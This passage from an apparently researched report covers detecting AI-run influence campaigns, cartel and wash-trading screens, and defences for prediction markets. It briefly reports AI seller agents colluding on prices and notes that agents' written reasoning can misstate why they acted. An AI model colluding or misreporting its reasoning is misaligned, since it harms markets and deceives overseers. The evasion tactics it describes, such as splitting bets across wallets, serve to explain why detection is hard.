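| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded messages with unusual names | 0.74–0.80 without the names |
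| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day |

Schroeder and colleagues were therefore right about copying, and timing was just as easy to disguise. Meaning was much harder to hide, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But 0.87 is less useful than it sounds, because when each channel posted only one vague message a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

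The base-rate problem applies here too. To catch 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to identify, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With ten campaign channels and 195 real ones, that means about eight correct flags and 32 false ones. The detector falsely flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli channels. A platform that removed every flagged channel would silence some political groups much more than others.

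Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents also ran the ordinary channels, and every detector failed. All the agents used the same model and reacted to the same news, so the ordinary channels scored about 40 times as high as real channels on similarity of meaning. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also picked up the campaign's message and repeated it in their own words, which made them look like part of the campaign. If many real users start to write with the same few models, campaigns on real platforms may become harder to find for the same reason.

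### Screens for cartels

Competition authorities have a similar problem with sellers, because a cartel's members try to look independent. A statistical screen searches prices or bids for patterns that are unlikely when sellers compete. One common screen divides the standard deviation of a price by its average. Suppose a competitive price averages $1.50 and typically varies by 12 cents, a ratio of 8%. If the price rises to $1.80 and varies by only two cents, the ratio falls to about 1%. Cartel members often avoid changing their prices because other members could mistake a change for cheating. Other screens look for market shares that hardly move, or for losing bids that seem too high to be serious.

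Researchers use the same approach to find fake trading when they can't see who made each trade. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, but made-up trade sizes may not follow this pattern. Sirolly and colleagues describe a study that compared crypto exchanges on this and two other measures, and estimated that more than 70% of the reported volume on unregulated exchanges was fake. This kind of screen can estimate the total amount of fake trading but can't identify which trades were fake.

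A screen gives investigators a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove collusion. Stable costs can also keep prices steady, as can pricing software that behaves in a fixed way. Tran and Yu's two pairs of AI sellers both charged $2.00 almost always, so the screen would flag both, but a forced price cut showed that only one pair punished cheating. The screen might also miss a cartel of informed traders, whose effect on the price is small compared with that of ordinary random trading. Agents' written reasoning isn't a reliable sign of collusion either, since it can misstate why they acted, as Ren and colleagues point out.

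### One operator or many similar agents

Suppose 200 wallets buy the same thinly traded contract within five minutes. The wash-trading method would probably miss them, because they are buying from other people. A link-based method would connect them by their timing and choice of contract, but would give the same result whether one person controlled all the wallets or 200 strangers used the same model.

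More of the same data won't show why two accounts are alike, because the p-value in Silva and colleagues' method only tests whether they are more alike than chance would make them. If the strangers' agents keep reading the same news, they will keep buying together, and the statistical evidence against them will keep growing.

To find out, investigators need evidence beyond the trading pattern, such as payment records, messages or tests of the agents. Outside researchers can rarely get such evidence. Even on a public blockchain, Sirolly and colleagues lost track of money that passed through large crypto exchanges.

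### Making a push more expensive

Because detection is so uncertain, it makes sense to also reduce what a manipulator can gain. Five defences do this in different ways.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Running many accounts | Less privacy, and some people can't take part | Kalshi has caught individual insiders, but has missed others |
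| Position limits | A large push from one account | Traders who correct the price face the same limit | Mostly theoretical |
| Averaging over time | A short push before settlement or publication | The number responds to news more slowly | Good for Polymarket's Bitcoin contract |
| Delayed settlement | Winning a bet with fake data | Winners wait longer for their money | One case in which two days might have been enough |
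| Published depth | Passing off a thin market as a deep one | Almost none | Indirect |

**Identity checks** are the only one of the five that directly limits how many accounts a person can have. They also make punishment possible. In February 2026, Kalshi published the results of an investigation for the first time. GBH (2026) reports that an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast, with "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. Kalshi says it froze the editor's account before he could withdraw any profit, suspended him for two years and fined him five times his initial trade.

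From January to March 2026, Kalshi began over 150 investigations into possible insider trading, stopped more than 100 suspicious trades and referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1*. It also began to check where some traders work. In April it suspended and fined three congressional candidates, as Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Kalshi takes action against three congressional candidates for ‘insider trading’*. But these numbers don't show how many cases it missed. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* describes a campaign worker whom Kalshi's monitoring did not stop from trading on their own race, even though the worker's name was in public campaign records.

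The figures also cover insiders, who trade on what they know, so they provide little information about groups of accounts that push a price together. Identity checks should make such groups harder to set up, but an operator can still rent accounts from real people. Outsiders have done much of the investigating on Polymarket because its trades are public, but they can't check Kalshi's investigations.

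Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting verified people post without showing their names, and verifying them again from time to time in case someone has hijacked an account. A small subscription fee could also deter operators with thousands of accounts, though it would exclude people who can't pay.

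**Position limits** cap how much one trader can bet on a contract. In Smart and colleagues' simulation, a trader's effect on the price depended on their share of the money in the market, so a limit should help, but without identity checks it can make things worse. Fine-Tributary could have got around a $1,000 limit by spreading the $44,000 over 44 wallets, while an honest trader with one wallet could have bet only $1,000 against the false price.

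**Averaging over time** works best against short pushes. If someone raises a price from 20 to 50 cents for two hours, the 24-hour average rises by only 2.5 cents. When Polymarket began to settle its Bitcoin contract on an average, the suspicious trading just before the close largely disappeared. Averaging would have done little against the pushes on Manifold, which lasted for weeks. It also makes the indicator slower to reflect real news, since a jump of ten cents would appear as only five after 12 hours. The average should give each minute the same weight, because wash traders could distort an average weighted by trading volume.

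**Delayed settlement** gives the publisher of the data time to correct it. Spotify took about two days to do this for "Earrings". At 4% annual interest, a winner who waits two days for $100 loses about two cents, though active traders would also lose the chance to use the money for other bets. A short delay doesn't help if the correction takes much longer. When Amazon deleted suspicious reviews, it took a median of 53 days, and few traders would wait that long.

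**Published depth** would show readers how easily the price moves. A broadcaster could show the odds alongside the amount of money needed to shift them by five points. This wouldn't stop anyone from pushing the price, but a push would achieve less if viewers could see that $100 was enough to move it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's $100 test suggests that the warning would apply to most small congressional markets, but it doesn't show whether viewers would heed it.

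Depth is also harder to fake than volume, but an operator could still place large offers just before a broadcaster checks the market and withdraw them afterwards. An exchange could make this riskier by publishing the average depth over the whole day, because the operator would have to leave the offers up for hours, where anyone could accept them.
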